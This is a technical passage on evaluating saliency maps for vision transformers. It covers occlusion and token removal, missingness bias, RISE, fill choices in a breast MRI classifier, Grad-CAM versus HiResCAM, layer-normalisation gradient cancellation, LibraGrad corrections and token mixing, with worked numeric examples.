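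Masking attention has the same effect without changing the length of the sequence. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, set the hidden token's similarity scores to a large negative number in every layer, so softmax gives it a weight of practically zero. The class token then ends up with the same vector as if the patch had never entered the model. (A readout that averages patches also has to leave the hidden token out of its average.)

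Suppose the class token's attention weights are 0.7 on a face patch, 0.2 on grass and 0.1 on itself. Removing the face patch's token from the sequence raises the weight on grass to 0.67 and the weight on the class token to 0.33. Painting the patch black instead leaves its token in the sequence with a position vector, so the token keeps some share of the attention and still passes a value to the class token.

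Removing tokens is harder in some transformers, such as Swin, whose attention windows and merging steps require a complete grid. Englebert and colleagues say their token-sampling method doesn't apply directly to Swin.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how a region is hidden rather than by the loss of its content. They removed 16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, painting them black for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and dropping the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and were largely unrelated to the picture by the time a quarter of it was gone. The transformer's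 predictions mostly stayed the same, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

They then tested how this affects LIME, which hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Across eight fill colours, the regions LIME ranked highest for the ResNet overlapped barely more than random selections would. Removing these regions flipped the ResNet's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. For the transformer, removing LIME's top-ranked regions flipped predictions clearly faster than removing random ones.

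The main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal, so it can't separate their effects. An additional experiment partly separates them by painting patches black for ViT-S as well. ViT-S showed much less bias than the ResNet with either method, and less when tokens were dropped than when patches were painted black. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the model, but token removal is still the better choice for ViT-S.

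Discarding tokens can still cause missingness bias, because a model trained only on complete images has never had to classify an incomplete set of tokens. Kang and colleagues' claim that it causes none is therefore too strong. Removing 98 patches departs much further from the model's training than removing one. Covert and colleagues treat partial images as outside the training distribution, and recommend either training the model with random masking or fine-tuning a copy so that its predictions from partial images stay close to the original model's predictions from full ones. Ideally, the copy's output would be the average of the original model's predictions over all images that share the visible patches. However, an auditor who uses the copy is measuring a different model from the one in service.

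Jain and colleagues consider this extra training unnecessary for vision transformers, because retraining ViT-S with half its patches missing barely changed how often its predictions flipped. But a prediction flips only when the top class changes. Covert and colleagues compare whole probability distributions, which can shift without a flip. Occlusion influence is a difference between scores, so Covert and colleagues' concern matters more here.

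### RISE and Transformer Input Sampling

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, hides many regions at once in random combinations. With Petsiuk and colleagues' settings, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth transitions, so that values between 0 and 1 appear at the edges.
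3. Cut out a 224 by 224 section at a random offset, which keeps the cell boundaries from always falling in the same place.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden areas, and record the class probability.
5. Repeat several thousand times and average the masks, weighting each by its probability.

The value at pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

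where $f$ gives the class probability, $M_i$ is mask number $i$, $N$ is the number of masks and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, if one ignores the smooth edges, this is the mean prediction over the masks that include the pixel.

Suppose an image has three patches and each mask keeps two of them. The model gives 0.9 for face and watermark, 0.8 for face and grass, and 0.4 for grass and watermark. Averaging the scores for the masks that keep each patch gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 for the face, 0.65 for the watermark and 0.60 for the grass. These averages are not occlusion influences, because the calculation never uses the full image and a patch with no effect would still get a value well above zero. The grass is below the overall mean of 0.70, but this doesn't show that it hurt the prediction, since every mask that keeps the grass removes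 another patch.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one convolutional network and 8,000 for another, with one forward pass per mask. Occluding single patches takes only 196 passes. The maps can still be noisy, and each grid cell is 32 pixels wide, twice the width of a ViT-B/16 patch.

Transformer Input Sampling, the method behind the kite example, replaces darkened pixels with missing tokens and random masks with masks based on the model's own activations. It first runs the full image and collects the patch tokens from every layer. In ViT-B/16 this gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 channels, each with one value per patch. A clustering algorithm condenses them into 1,024 typical patterns. For each pattern, the method keeps the 98 patches with the highest values, passes only those tokens and the class token through the model, and records the class probability $w_j$. The value of patch $p$ is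 its average over the masks that kept it:

$$T_p = \frac{\sum_j w_j M_{jp}}{\sum_j M_{jp}}$$

where $M_{jp}$ is 1 if mask $j$ keeps the patch and 0 otherwise. Englebert and colleagues got good results with as few as 128 masks. There is no fill to choose, but half of the image is missing in every pass, so the method depends heavily on how the model copes with partial input. Because the masks follow the model's activations, patches with similar activations also tend to stay or go together, which makes it harder to separate their effects.

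The choice of fill matters again when someone tests the finished map by painting over pixels. For ViT-Base, these maps had a deletion score of 0.10 with black and 0.39 with blur, where a lower score means that the probability fell sooner. Using blur can also change which method scores best.

### Four fills in a breast MRI classifier

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much such choices affect conclusions about heatmaps in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their classifier splits a three-dimensional breast scan into slices. A vision transformer processes each slice, and a second transformer combines the slices to predict "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split 1,022 scans of single breasts into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

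They made heatmaps with seven methods, removed patches in steps of 5%, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and computed the deletion score under four ways of hiding a patch. Three of these filled the patch with "black", "white", or the lowest intensity in the scan. The "black" and "white" values were both far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The fourth was attention masking. The table gives the scores for a random ranking and three of the methods. HiResCAM multiplies each token's activations element-wise by that token's gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers.

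| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beats a random ranking by only 0.008 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black patches. Black patches make the model's confidence collapse whichever patches they cover, so the order hardly matters. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods better. However, filling with the lowest intensity separated Grad-CAM from random almost as well, so the problem with black seems to be its extreme value more than the use of a fill.

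The order of the two best methods also changes with the fill, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The intervals also overlap when the test covers only the first 30% of patches. Gradient Attention Rollout leads Grad-CAM by 0.110 to 0.117 in that test, but neither is clearly better.

Averaging over classes caused a larger reversal. Last-layer attention maps are not specific to a class, so for a fair comparison, Poolpol and colleagues made class-neutral versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, ordinary Grad-CAM scored 0.336, last-layer attention 0.407, and class-neutral Grad-CAM 0.475. Whether Grad-CAM outperforms attention therefore depends on whether its maps are class-specific.

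These results come from one task and one architecture, and the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. A heatmap can still be faithful to a weak classifier, because faithfulness is about how well the heatmap reflects what the model does, even when the model is wrong. But it remains unclear whether the same methods would rank highest with a stronger model.

### The control region

None of these choices guarantees that a drop in the score comes from the lost content. In one of Sridhar and colleagues' examples, a ViT-B/16 classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Someone who looked only at the drop would conclude that those parts had been evidence for the tumour. Deletion tests have the same weakness. The score falls both when information disappears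 and when the image stops resembling the training data, so *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses random masks as a reference.

Every occlusion test therefore needs a control: hide an irrelevant region of the same size and shape, in the same way, and see how far the score falls. With $m$ control regions $C_1$ to $C_m$, the part of the influence that needs explaining is

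$$\Delta_R - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_{C_j}$$

Suppose that painting the terrier photograph's watermark black lowers the probability by 0.05, and that painting black squares on 20 plain patches of grass lowers it by 0.04 to 0.06, with a mean of 0.048. The drop for the watermark is only 0.002 larger than the mean drop for grass, well within the spread of the controls. If dropping the watermark's token also lowers the probability by 0.05, but dropping a grass token never lowers it by more than 0.002, the watermark's content almost certainly matters.

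Using several control patches reduces the risk of relying on a bad one, since a patch that looks irrelevant to a person may affect the model's output. The controls should also be about as bright as the tested region, because a black square changes a dark background very little and makes the fill itself seem to have little effect.

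## What averaging, clipping and local slopes do to the map

Grad-CAM and an occlusion test give the same values when a model averages its $n$ patch tokens and passes the average to a linear classifier. The gradients are the same for every patch, so averaging them over patches loses no information. Before Grad-CAM drops negative values, it gives patch $i$ the value $w\cdot A_i/n$, where $A_i$ is the patch's token and $w$ holds the class's weights, one for each channel. The patch adds exactly this amount to the logit, so setting its token to zero lowers the logit by the same amount. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) applies this weighting to transformers that average their patches, with no change to the model and no extra training.

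Take four patches for which $w\cdot A_i$ is 4, 2, 1 and −3. Leaving out the bias, the logit is 1, and the four values are 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.75. Removing a token is slightly different from zeroing it, because the readout then averages over three patches. It lowers the logit by 1.0, 0.33, 0 and −1.33. The sizes differ but the order is the same. (Both interventions act on the final tokens. Hiding pixels would also change the other patches' tokens, through attention in earlier blocks.)

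### A class token that attends unevenly

Now let a class token collect the evidence through attention, as in the last block of ViT-B/16. With a single head and a linear readout,

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(v\cdot A_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1$$

where $p_i$ is the attention weight on patch $i$ and $v$ is the direction in a token that raises the logit. Assume for now that each weight depends only on the patch's position. The gradient at patch $i$ is $p_i v$, and the pooled gradient is

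$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i v = \frac{v}{n}$$

The attention weights no longer appear, so Grad-CAM gives patch $i$ the value $v\cdot A_i/n$, as if the class token attended equally to every patch. The table shows this calculation for the same four patches with uneven attention, which makes the logit 1.65.

| Patch | $v\cdot A_i$ | Attention | Grad-CAM | Element-wise map | Drop when zeroed | Drop when removed |
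|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.24 |

Patch 1 is brightest in the Grad-CAM heatmap because its content aligns best with $v$. Patch 2's content is half as strong, but the class token gives it 14 times as much attention, so it contributes 1.40 of the logit's 1.65. Zeroing or removing patch 2 therefore lowers the logit far more than doing the same to any other patch.

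In this model, the effect of zeroing a patch is $n p_i$ times its unclipped Grad-CAM value. In ViT-B/16, the effect is 19.6 times that value for a patch that receives 10% of the attention, and about a fifth of it for one that receives 0.1%. If a face patch in the terrier photograph has $v\cdot A = 3$ and 1% of the attention, and the watermark has $v\cdot A = 1$ and 30%, the face is three times as bright in the heatmap. But zeroing the face lowers the logit by only 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the watermark.

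Patch 3 behaves differently under the two interventions. Zeroing its content takes away the 0.20 it was adding and leaves its attention weight where it was, now spent on nothing. Removing its token, as in the token-removal tests, hands that weight to the other patches. Their weighted average is (0.20 + 1.40 − 0.15)/0.80 = 1.81, which is higher than the 1 that patch 3 offered, so the logit rises to 1.81. In general, with $y_{-i}$ for the logit after removal,

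$$y - y_{-i} = p_i\,(v\cdot A_i - y_{-i})$$

A patch that contains evidence for the class can still lower the score by drawing attention away from patches with better evidence. A negative occlusion influence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the patch contains evidence against the class.

In a real transformer, attention depends on the tokens' content, so changing a token also changes its weight. One might hope that this brings the attention weights back into the pooled gradient, but it doesn't. Let $u$ be the direction that raises a patch's attention score before the softmax. The gradient becomes

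$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i} = p_i v + p_i\,(v\cdot A_i - y)\,u$$

Summed over the patches, the second term is zero, because $\sum_i p_i (v\cdot A_i) = y$ and the weights add up to 1. The pooled gradient is still $v/n$. (If the class token also attends to itself, a remainder survives that depends on how much weight it keeps.)

With several heads, the pooled gradient is the sum of their separate directions divided by $n$, and these directions can cancel. Suppose a feature raises the class logit through one head and lowers it through a second, and the two heads attend to different parts of the picture. If their directions are $v$ and $-v$, the pooled gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank, even though the logit depends on how the two parts differ in that feature.

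### Keeping each token's own gradient

An element-wise map skips the averaging. Multiplying each token in the four-patch example by its own gradient and summing the channels gives

$$A_i\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i} = p_i\,(v\cdot A_i)$$

when attention is fixed, which is exactly the effect of zeroing the patch. The element-wise column in the table matches the zeroing column except for patch 4, whose −0.15 becomes 0 when the software drops negatives.

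HiResCAM is an element-wise map of this kind. Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed it in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* because Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's whole feature map by a single number. That can strengthen, weaken or invert the pattern, but it can't change one part relative to another. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 in two cells, and the classifier weights it by 3 in the first cell and −1 in the second. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells the same positive value, even though their actual contributions are 3 and −1.

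The guarantee behind HiResCAM covers convolutional networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias. The gradients are the weights, so multiplying them element-wise by the activations gives the terms of the sum. If the network averages each feature map before the fully connected layer, HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin state that neither method comes with a proof for any other architecture.

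The comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM used photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset and variants of two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, without the average pooling that would have made the maps identical. The mean distance between a Grad-CAM map and the true terms of the sum ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across the 20 classes and two networks. For HiResCAM it was 0 by construction. Crowd workers also compared pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. Although Grad-CAM misrepresented the final layer, for most classes they more often found its map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant. In chest scans, however, the same spreading made lung findings appear to depend on the heart and the body wall.

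The proof doesn't carry over to ViT-B/16 at the usual hook point in the last block. A softmax, a feed-forward network and two further layer normalisations lie between that point and the logit, so the logit isn't a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax alone is enough to break the match. In the four-patch example, if the attention weights came from the tokens' content, the unclipped element-wise values would add up to about 2.12 instead of 1.65. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derive the general form of this error in *XAI for Transformers*. The error depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the tokens' content, which is rarely zero because the scores are computed from the content.

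### What dropping negatives removes

Grad-CAM's last step clips negative sums to zero, which gives patch 4 the same value as a patch with no evidence. Before clipping, the two differ by 0.75, more than the difference between patches 1 and 2. The clipped heatmap therefore can't distinguish plain grass from a cat that pulls the model towards another class. If half of the 196 patches in a photograph have negative sums, 98 of them are tied at zero, and a rank correlation or deletion test has to order them by an arbitrary rule.

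Some methods keep the sign of each value. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) presents BiCAM, which shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue. In its maps for ViT-B/16 on a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the elephant is red and the zebra blue for the class "tusker", and the colours are swapped for the class "zebra".

BiCAM is more than Grad-CAM without the final clipping. At each layer it takes the value vector $V_i$ that attention would move from patch $i$, multiplies it by the gradient $g$ of the logit at the class token's attention output, and weights the result by the class token's attention $\alpha_i$. For a single head, this is

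$$M_i = \alpha_i\,(V_i\cdot g)$$

BiCAM adds these values over the heads and over the last two thirds of the blocks, which in ViT-B/16 means eight of twelve.

In the four-patch example, $V_i\cdot g$ equals $v\cdot A_i$, so ordinary attention weights would give 0.20, 1.40, 0.20 and −0.15, the same values as zeroing each patch. But Su and Luo first divide the attention scores by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even, at 0.13, 0.48, 0.26 and 0.13. The map becomes 0.52, 0.97, 0.26 and −0.39. As the temperature increases further, the weights approach 0.25 each and the map approaches the unclipped Grad-CAM values. The temperature is meant to smooth the map, but it also determines how much the map reflects the model's actual attention.

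A negative value in such a map is a slope. Su and Luo say that their negative values mark directions in which a tiny change lowers the score, and that they don't show what would happen if the patch were removed. Positive values don't show the effect of removal either. Patch 3 has a positive value at any temperature, but removing it raises the logit.

### Slopes and finite changes

Everything so far has kept the relation between a token's content and the logit simple. In a deep network, the relation is often curved, and a slope measured at one point can be a poor guide to the effect of removing something entirely. Suppose a patch with activation $x$ adds

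$$g(x) = \frac{x}{1+x}$$

to the logit. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. At $x = 9$ the patch adds 0.90, but the slope is only 0.01, since more of the same evidence would barely help. Lowering the activation from 9 to 8 costs 0.011, close to what the slope predicts. Lowering it to zero costs 0.90, ten times the product of slope and activation.

Add a second patch with an activation of 1, which contributes 0.50 and has a slope of 0.25. The pooled slope is 0.13.

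| Patch | Activation | Slope | Element-wise map | Grad-CAM | Drop when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Unsaturated | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Here Grad-CAM ranks the patches correctly, though it exaggerates the difference between them, while the element-wise map ranks them in the wrong order. Grad-CAM gets the order right because it averages the saturated patch's slope with its neighbour's steeper one. Averaging can therefore remove an error as well as create one, so an element-wise map isn't always more faithful. Saturation may partly explain why HiResCAM scored worse than Grad-CAM under every fill in the breast MRI experiment by Poolpol and colleagues, though their experiment wasn't designed to isolate that effect.

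Some attribution methods are designed to measure the whole change instead of the final slope. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline such as zero, averages the slope at many points on the way to the actual input, and multiplies that average by the distance travelled. On this curve, with enough points, it gives 0.90 for the saturated patch. DeepLIFT, as *MambaLIFT* (2026) summarises it, passes differences from a reference input through the network, so the relevant ratio for the saturated patch is 0.90/9 = 0.10 instead of the slope of 0.01. Both methods need a starting point, so the user must choose what replaces the missing content, as in occlusion tests. In the four-patch example, replacing each token with one for which $v\cdot A = 1$ would lower the logit by 0.15, 0.70, 0 and −0.20, so patch 3 contributes nothing by that standard.

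### How layer normalisation cancels a token's own gradient

At the output of block 11 in ViT-B/16, an element-wise map fails completely. A patch token $z_i$ leaving that block can still affect the logit, but only through the final block's attention step, and it has to pass through a layer normalisation first. (It also continues along its own residual stream to the final patch token, which the readout ignores.) Because layer normalisation removes a token's overall scale, multiplying the whole token by a positive number $c$ changes nothing:

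$$y(\ldots, c z_i, \ldots) = y(\ldots, z_i, \ldots)$$

This ignores a tiny constant that the software adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Since the logit doesn't change with $c$, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at $c = 1$ is

$$\sum_k z_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_{i,k}} = 0$$

The left side is the value of patch $i$ in an element-wise map. It is zero for every patch, image and class, regardless of how much the patch matters.

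A token with three channels shows the cancellation. Let $z = (3, 1, -1)$. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1.63, so normalisation turns it into (1.22, 0, −1.22). Suppose the logit is the first of these numbers. Its gradients with respect to the original channels are 0.102, −0.204 and 0.102. Multiplying them by the activations gives 0.306, −0.204 and −0.102, which add up to zero. If the gradient is instead taken with respect to the normalised channels, it is 1 for the first channel and 0 for the others, so the element-wise products add up to 1.22.

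Ali and colleagues show that, with the small constant $\epsilon$ included, the sum before the normalisation exactly equals the sum after it multiplied by $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \text{variance})$. If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is one millionth, about a millionth of the original value remains. Rescaling would then amplify this remainder, along with any rounding errors, into a heatmap of normal brightness.

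The cancellation fits a finding by Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*. Their method multiplies each token entering the last attention layer by its gradient and keeps the sign. They found that tokens taken after the layer normalisation gave far better maps than tokens taken before it. They also note that their values would be exact contributions only if the class score depended linearly on the tokens, but attention makes the dependence nonlinear.

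Grad-CAM avoids the blank map by averaging. At this hook point, its value for patch $i$ is the patch's token multiplied by the average of all 196 gradients. The patch's own gradient contributes nothing, so any brightness in the patch comes from the gradients at other patches. Those gradients measure how the logit would respond to changes in other tokens, each with its own mean, standard deviation and attention weight.

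The final layer normalisation has a related effect on the class token. The final class token is the sum of its starting vector and the blocks' 24 additions to it. The dot products of these 25 vectors with the gradient of the logit at the final class token must add up to zero, even if the logit is 12. If the dot products for the parts that carry evidence from the patches have a positive sum, those for the remaining parts must have a negative sum of the same size. The normalisation can therefore partly determine the balance between positive and negative values in a signed map.

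### Correcting the gradients

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace the weakness of gradient-based maps in transformers to operations of this kind. They start from a property called FullGrad-completeness. A function has it if multiplying the inputs and biases by their gradients, and adding up the products, gives back the output:

$$\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial b_k} = y$$

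Here $x_j$ are the inputs, $b_k$ the biases and $y$ the output. Classical convolutional networks with ReLU have this property almost everywhere, because around any input they behave like a linear function plus a constant. Transformers multiply and divide quantities that both depend on the input. Multiplying two complete functions gives a total of twice the output. For instance, $x^2$ has a slope of $2x$, and multiplying the slope by $x$ gives $2x^2$. Dividing one complete function by another gives a total of zero, and layer normalisation behaves almost the same way. Some routes through the network therefore count twice in the total, while others contribute almost nothing.

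Completeness constrains only the sum of the contributions, so a single contribution can differ from the effect of removing that part. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1. The gradient products are 1 for each input and −1.5 for the bias, which sum to 0.5. But zeroing either input lowers the output by only 0.5.

LibraGrad leaves the forward pass alone and changes only how gradients travel back. It treats three quantities as constants during the backward pass:

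- the attention weights, so that gradients reach the tokens only through their values;
- the standard deviation in each layer normalisation;
- the gate in activation functions such as GELU, which multiply their input by a number that depends on the input.

Where a network multiplies two parallel branches, LibraGrad halves each branch's gradient. In the three-channel example, holding the standard deviation fixed changes the gradients to 0.408, −0.204 and −0.204. Multiplying these gradients by the activations and adding the results now gives 1.22, the correct total. Ali and colleagues had proposed the same treatment of attention weights and layer normalisation two years earlier.

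Mehri and colleagues tested the correction by removing patch tokens in the order each map ranked them, most important first. Their score is 100 minus the area under the resulting accuracy curve, so higher is better, unlike with a deletion score. The table shows ImageNet results for five of their models. GradCAM+ is a variant of Grad-CAM that combines several layers.

| Model | Random order | GradCAM+ | GradCAM+ corrected | HiResCAM | HiResCAM corrected |
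|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 26.5 | 45.6 | 61.4 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| ViT-L | 29.5 | 48.6 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 49.0 |
| EVA2-S | 21.2 | 47.1 | 67.0 | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| FlexiViT-L | 19.2 | 28.7 | 33.7 | 23.8 | 56.5 |
| DeiT3-H | 29.0 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 25.8 | 53.8 |

Uncorrected HiResCAM scored worse than a random order on ViT-L and DeiT3-H, and the correction roughly doubled its score on both. This is strong evidence that the backward pass, and not only the averaging step, distorted the maps. The evidence is weaker for ordinary Grad-CAM because GradCAM+ draws on more than one layer.

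In an additional experiment on EVA2-S, the correction for layer normalisation mattered most. The experiment used FullGrad+, which combines gradient products from all layers and from the biases. FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with every correction and 48.0 with none. Leaving out only the layer normalisation correction gave 49.9, leaving out only the attention correction gave 65.2, and leaving out only the activation function correction gave 71.6. The corrections also interact. Leaving out both the attention and layer normalisation corrections gave 61.2, which is better than leaving out the layer normalisation correction alone. The cancellation derived above is therefore a practical problem, but fixing one operation at a time can give misleading results.

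Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal, but their tables include a few exceptions. On a dataset of bone X-rays, the correction lowered the score of the simplest method, input multiplied by gradient, from 25.5 to 21.6. It also reduced GradCAM+'s agreement with object outlines on DeiT3-H from 60.3 to 46.7, although the removal score for the same model rose. They left out occlusion-based methods because, they argue, these come close to optimising the test, so the results don't show how near a corrected map gets to an occlusion map.

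A corrected map can't match an occlusion test in every case, because the map holds attention fixed, while removing a token lets attention change. In the four-patch example, patch 3 keeps its value of 0.20 when the attention weights are frozen, but removing the patch raises the logit by 0.16.

Later methods address this problem in different ways. *HiLRP* (2026) also holds the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers constant, and its algorithm stops if it finds a normalisation layer without this correction. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) multiplies each layer's gradients by a single number so that the gradients of all layers have the same overall size. This changes how much each layer contributes when a method combines several, but it can't restore a token whose products already cancel, because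 their sum remains zero after scaling.

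## Why a late token need not describe its own patch

Arranging late tokens in a 14 by 14 grid assumes that token $i$ still stands for patch $i$. This is true at the input, where the model computes each token from one patch and its position, but every attention step then mixes in content from other tokens. Wall and colleagues point out that reshaping the tokens into a grid doesn't imply that the transformer represents the image that way, and that the assumption may fail after a lot of global mixing. Any resulting error would remain even if Grad-CAM weighted the tokens perfectly, unlike the errors in the previous section, which came from the weighting.

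### Mixing and the residual path

An attention step keeps a token's own content through the residual path and adds content from the tokens it attends to. If a grass token attends to a face patch with a weight of 0.6, its output is its original grass content plus 0.6 times the face's value vector and smaller amounts from other tokens. In the next block, a token in the corner may attend to the grass token and pick up some of the face's content without attending to the face itself.

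The balance between what a token keeps and what it receives determines how much of a late token still comes from its own patch. Suppose each block keeps a share $r$ of every token and replaces the rest with the average of all $n$ tokens. After $L$ blocks, the share from the token's own patch is

$$r^L + \frac{1-r^L}{n}$$

With 12 blocks, 196 patches and $r = 0.5$, this is 0.53%, compared with 0.51% for every other patch, so the tokens are practically interchangeable. With $r = 0.9$ it is 29%, compared with 0.37% for every other patch. Even then, 71% of the token comes from the rest of the image. (Real attention isn't uniform, and each block also transforms the content it passes on, so these shares are only a rough guide.)

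### A two-patch example

Let patch 1 show an object, with $x_1 = 10$, and let patch 2 be plain background, with $x_2 = 0$. One mixing step, with the residual path folded into the weights, gives

$$h_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 2, \qquad h_2 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 = 9$$

and the readout averages the two, so $y = (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5$. The slope is 0.5 at both positions, so averaging the gradients loses nothing.

| Position | Input | Late token | Grad-CAM | Drop when hidden |
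|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (object) | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

The heatmap describes the late tokens exactly. Its values add up to the score, and zeroing $h_2$ would lower the score by 4.5. But nearly all of $h_2$ came from the object, so the heatmap is brightest on patch 2, which contributed nothing to the score. Filling patch 1 with zeros lowers the score by 5.5, while filling patch 2 with zeros leaves it unchanged.

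More generally, let $M_{ij}$ be the weight with which position $i$ draws on patch $j$, and $w_i$ the readout's weight on position $i$. For a linear model with fixed mixing weights, the exact contribution $C_i$ of late token $i$ and the occlusion influence $\Delta_j$ of patch $j$ are

$$C_i = w_i \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \Delta_j = x_j \sum_i w_i M_{ij}$$

$C_i$ is the total contribution that arrived at position $i$, while $\Delta_j$ is the total contribution that patch $j$ sent to all positions. The $C_i$ and the $\Delta_j$ each sum to $y$, but they can distribute it very differently.

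Removing tokens widens the gap in this example. Without token 2, token 1 can attend only to itself, and the score rises from 5.5 to 10. The background patch then has an occlusion influence of −4.5, while its heatmap value is +4.5.

### How local tokens are in trained models

Early evidence suggested that whether a late token describes its own patch depends on whether the model classifies from a class token or from the average of its patch tokens. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used a measure of similarity between sets of representations to compare final-block tokens with patches of the input image. In models with a class token, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. Localisation was much weaker in models that average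 their patch tokens. In those models, a classifier trained on one late token did about as well as one trained on all of them pooled, which suggests that the late tokens all held similar, global information.

On this evidence, the models in which Grad-CAM's weights are exact at the final tokens are also those whose final tokens are least tied to their own patches, as in the two-patch example.

Later work casts doubt on how local the tokens are in class-token models too. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reports that in its 2022 experiments, a single last-layer patch token was enough to classify 75.75% of the validation images, averaged over patch positions. It concludes that the last layer mixes tokens until they hold roughly the same information. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a token with hundreds of channels can retain traces of its own patch and also encode the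 class of the whole image. But Grad-CAM weights channels by their effect on the class score, so it may mostly pick out the information that the tokens share.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a token's grid position from its final vector. For ordinary tokens in DeiT3-M, a model trained on ImageNet labels, the probe was right 7.53% of the time. Chance is about 0.5% on a 14 by 14 grid, so some positional information survives. But the average error was 4.29 patches, compared with 5.35 for always guessing the centre. In the largest version of DINOv2, a family of models trained on images without labels, accuracy was 45.48% on a finer grid. The researchers attribute DINOv2's advantage to a training task in which the model must use tokens to predict the content of masked patches.

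*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) provides the closest parallel in a trained model to the two-patch example. It scores each patch in an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 by the similarity between the patch's final token and the final class token. Most of the high-scoring patches were background. Masking the highest-scoring patches in the input image didn't reduce accuracy, even when more than half the image was masked, and in one case raised it by 1.2%. Masking the lowest-scoring patches reduced accuracy by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were masked. So the tokens most similar to the model's summary of the image were at positions whose pixels had little effect on its accuracy.

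Shi and colleagues attribute this to "lazy aggregation," in which a model trained only on whole-image labels spreads information about the object into the plentiful background tokens. To test the role of mixing, they trained smaller models in which attention could reach only nearby patches. With this restriction in every layer, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's box in 59.8% of images instead of 50.1%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. This supports the idea that global attention contributes to the misplacement. However, the patches were scored by similarity to the class token, and Grad-CAM, which relies on alignment with a gradient, can pick out different ones.

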